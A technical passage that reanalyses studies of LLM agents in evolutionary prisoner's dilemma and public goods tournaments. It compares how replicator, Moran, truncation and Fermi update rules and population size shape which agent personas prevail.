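A strategy with two copies therefore keeps exactly two unless it scores about 12 per cent above the average or 13 per cent below it. In the advanced tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any of the four updates. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this chance of ending an equilibrium "sweet spot". But under the replicator map, shares stop changing only if all the strategies in use earn the same score, whereas here scores could have differed by more than a quarter without changing the number of copies. Without rounding, a strategy whose relative fitness stayed at 1.1 would have more than doubled its numbers over four updates, and one at 0.9 would have lost more than half.

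Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so small differences in the final counts are weak evidence. In the advanced tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, OpenAI's model finished with three copies and Google's Gemini with two. When a random player rejoined the population in every phase, Gemini finished with three and OpenAI's model with two. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the reversal to Gemini's greater flexibility, but each count changed by only one copy.

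### How the size correction removes strategies

The tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending had the most dramatic result. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated and was extinct after two updates. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting.

The published counts suggest that the size correction caused the early extinctions. In the first update, Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat gained two copies each, and two other strategies lost both of theirs. In the second, the two leaders gained seven copies between them, while three other strategies lost two each and a fourth lost one. Removing agents from the bottom of the ranking until the population is the right size produces this pattern. Rounding alone would remove both copies of a strategy only if the strategy scored less than half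 the average, which is implausible for GPT-4o mini, since it averaged 2.171 points per move. The correction works like truncation selection, which removes the lowest scorers however small their deficit.

Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move, only slightly more than GPT-4o mini, but the two averages cover different phases. GPT-4o mini played only in the first two, when many opponents still cooperated. Gemini also played in the last two, when it faced only itself and suspicious tit-for-tat and could earn little more than 1 point per move. Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that such a small difference led to such a large victory, but the averages don't measure how far apart the models were when the rule removed GPT-4o mini.

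Defectors should still win under a different update rule, since matches this short do not reward reciprocity, though how quickly they win should depend on the rule. Suppose four unconditional defectors start among 20 tit-for-tat players. After four generations, defectors make up 44 per cent of the population under the replicator map with C = 0, and 82 per cent if the map uses squared fitness. In the tournament, every strategy that opened by cooperating was gone after three updates.

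The final split of 16 to eight also depends on the rule. Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat mostly defected against each other and earned nearly the same payoffs. They could coexist in almost any proportion for a long time under the replicator equation, but drift would eventually eliminate one of them in the Moran process.

The unweighted average can cause a further distortion. The seventh tournament had 20 agents: four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, a Bayesian program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Before the third update, one random player was left. Suppose its relative fitness was 0.70 and the other four strategies were almost tied at 1.075, with GPT-4o mini very slightly behind. The rule would then have worked like this:

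| | Claude | Bayesian | Gemini | GPT-4o mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies before the update | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Copies × squared relative fitness | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.49 |
| After rounding | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After the size correction | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The last row matches the published counts. A single poor scorer lowers the average, so everyone else scores above it. The population then has three agents too many, and the rule removes all three from GPT-4o mini. If the rule had instead scaled all the counts down in proportion, GPT-4o mini would have kept about five copies.

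Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the decline to more ruthless opponents exploiting GPT-4o mini. That explanation may be right, since the scores in this example are hypothetical, but the update rule could have produced the same decline even if the scores were nearly tied. No counts changed in the next phase, so GPT-4o mini must have scored within about 9 per cent of the average.

### The Moran process with twelve agents

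Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used the Moran process, in which one agent at a time reproduces and another dies. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each prompt style. In every match, an agent drew a random strategy from the set for its attitude and played 1,000 rounds. Fitness was the total payoff, with no added baseline. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

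Each population had 12 agents and started with either four of each attitude, or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other two attitudes. There was no mutation, so every run continued until only one attitude remained.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same design to newer American models, with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did the same for four Chinese models. The next table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, as a range across models and prompt styles. The first row gives the percentage expected from drift alone.

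| Study and models | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| Willis and colleagues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–19 | 15–37 | 35–66 | 41–63 |
| Zúñiga Bolívar: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–27 | 14–40 | 12–65 | 52–77 |
| Zúñiga Bolívar: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 | 1–23 | 25–44 | 17–70 | 55–80 |

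Without noise, aggressive agents nearly always did worse than drift alone would predict. But with so few agents, chance can overcome even a large payoff difference. In the default condition for Qwen3-Max, cooperative and neutral agents earned 3 points per round from each other, while aggressive agents earned about 1 point from everyone. Under the replicator equation, aggression would die out in any population where it started below about 99.9 per cent. The standard formula for the Moran process, applied to the published payoffs, gives aggression a 20 per cent chance of taking over if it starts with eight agents and a 1 per cent chance if it starts with four. The simulations gave 19 and 1 per cent. With ten times as many agents in the same proportions, an aggressive majority's chance would be a few in a million.

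Noise generally brings the results closer to drift because it narrows the payoff differences. In the noisy default condition for GPT-4o, aggressive agents earned less than the others against every type of opponent. Aggression was therefore strictly dominated and would die out under the replicator equation from any starting mix. But in the Moran process, it took over in 59 per cent of runs that began with an aggressive majority.

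Cooperative and neutral attitudes often had nearly equal chances of winning against each other. Both usually cooperated almost all the time when they met, so they earned nearly the same. Under the replicator equation, they could coexist for a very long time. Each Moran run instead counts as a win for one or the other, so an even mixture appears as a series of wins split between them.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of 12 conditions for the American models but in only six of 12 for the Chinese ones. A language model had translated the written strategies into code. When a different model retranslated a tenth of them, the most common outcome changed in five of the 12 conditions for the Chinese models, each time between cooperative and neutral, and the count for cooperation rose to nine. The share of aggressive outcomes changed by at most four percentage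 points. The finding that aggression rarely wins from an equal start is therefore much firmer than any ranking of the cooperative and neutral attitudes.

### Three rules on one payoff matrix

The payoffs that Willis and colleagues published can also go into other rules. These are the average payoffs per round for GPT-4o with the default prompt and no noise:

| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
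|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The next table compares the results of their Moran runs with calculations for the other two rules.

| Rule | Four of each attitude | Eight aggressive, two of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | Aggression dies out | Aggression dies out |
| Moran process, 12 agents | Aggression takes over in 14% of runs | Aggression takes over in 66% of runs |
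| Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule, 12 agents | Aggression is gone after three updates | Nothing ever changes |

With an aggressive majority, the three rules lead to three different outcomes. In an infinite population that is two-thirds aggressive, aggressive agents average 1.93 per round and the others 2.03, so aggression declines. It spreads only if it starts above about 76 per cent. In a population of 12, however, agents do not play themselves, so an aggressive agent meets seven aggressive agents and four others, while a cooperative agent meets eight aggressive agents and three others. This difference is just enough for all three attitudes to earn 1.94. Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule then leaves every count unchanged. The Moran process starts from the same tie, but chance moves the population towards one side or the other.

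The Moran result therefore depends on population size. With the same payoffs and starting proportions, the formula gives aggression a 61 per cent chance of taking over in a population of 12, about 26 per cent in one of 120 and less than 1 per cent in one of 1,200. Russell and colleagues describe the replicator equation as an approximation to a Moran process with imitation, but 12 agents are too few for the approximation to predict the outcome here.

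Under all three rules, a population made up almost entirely of aggressive agents resists newcomers on average, because aggression is the only best reply to itself. The three rules also produce the same direction of change from an equal start, where the payoff differences are larger.

### Replicator flows between types of agent

Two studies apply the replicator equation directly to the average payoffs that types of agent earn against each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponent's code before playing. One type of agent aimed only to maximise its payoff, a second also had to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third was told to deceive where useful. Each pairing had ten independent runs, and in each run the agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds.

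In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the flow had two stable states, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. If these are strict equilibria, they should also be stable under the replicator map, although the boundary between their basins of attraction may move. In a small Moran population, chance would help determine which state the population reaches.

They also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Every path in this game led to a population of pure payoff maximisers. Payoffs can be negative, so anyone repeating the analysis with roulette-wheel selection might have to choose a baseline C. The printed replicator equation lacks the brackets around the payoff difference, so taken literally it would not keep the shares summing to 1.

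Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave the model Gemma 3 12B a neutral, deceptive or benevolent persona. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds with messages and 15 without, and a tenth of moves were reversed at random. The published payoff matrix, which appears to be for games with messages, is:

| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
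|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent persona does best against every opponent and the deceptive persona does worst. Under the replicator equation, any population that starts with all three personas therefore ends up benevolent. But benevolent agents outscore neutral ones by only 0.01 when nearly everyone is neutral.

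To see how much such small differences matter, Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times and recalculated the flow for each sample. In games with messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the samples. Without them, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent and an all-deceptive one in 26 per cent. Resampling shows how uncertain the payoffs are, but it does not test whether the outcome depends on the update rule.

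In a tournament with two copies of each persona, Payne and Alloui-Cros's rule would not have shown the decline of the deceptive persona. The relative fitnesses are 1.01 for neutral, 0.89 for deceptive and 1.10 for benevolent, all too close to 1 to change any count, so the population would stay the same forever. With eight copies of each, the first update would leave nine neutral, six deceptive and nine benevolent agents.

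### Varying the strength of selection

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who imitate one another. Each user runs an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. In every generation, each user looks at one random other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

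1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

This is called the Fermi rule, and β sets the strength of selection. Payoffs range from 0 to 1 and β is 1, so a user copies someone with the same payoff half the time and someone with the largest possible payoff advantage only 73 per cent of the time. Mutation occasionally changes a user's model or attitude.

The users played three games in which individuals can benefit from others' contributions. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100 generations. When 64 users played together, selfish users made up 81 to 91 per cent of the population, depending on the game. In groups of four, they made up 44 to 82 per cent.

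Results varied widely between runs, so these averages do not describe a stable mixture that every run reached. For example, selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 38 per cent in one game with groups of four. The standard error was 2 points over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs.

Willis and colleagues also varied β and found that the results were sensitive to it. But their conclusion that larger groups carry a greater risk of poor outcomes did not change, so it is more credible than any of the exact shares.

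Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether the update rule or the population size explains why aggression usually loses in the Moran studies, while selfishness wins in these larger populations. The games also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector directly, but in a group of 64, withholding a contribution hurts everyone.

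*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares language models' play with the Fermi rule's predictions for 100 agents who use four standard strategies under the same payoffs. As with Boltzmann selection, only the product of β and the payoff scale matters. The appendix repeats the calculation for five values of β, which tests the strength of selection on a single game but not a different kind of rule.

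A condition with no selection can help separate the effect of the update rule from changes that would have happened anyway. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) recounts, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let the top half of a population survive each generation of a game about donating to others. New agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. But new agents may have tended to write more or less cooperative strategies whatever the selection rule, which would be a bias in mutation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore includes a condition with no selection.
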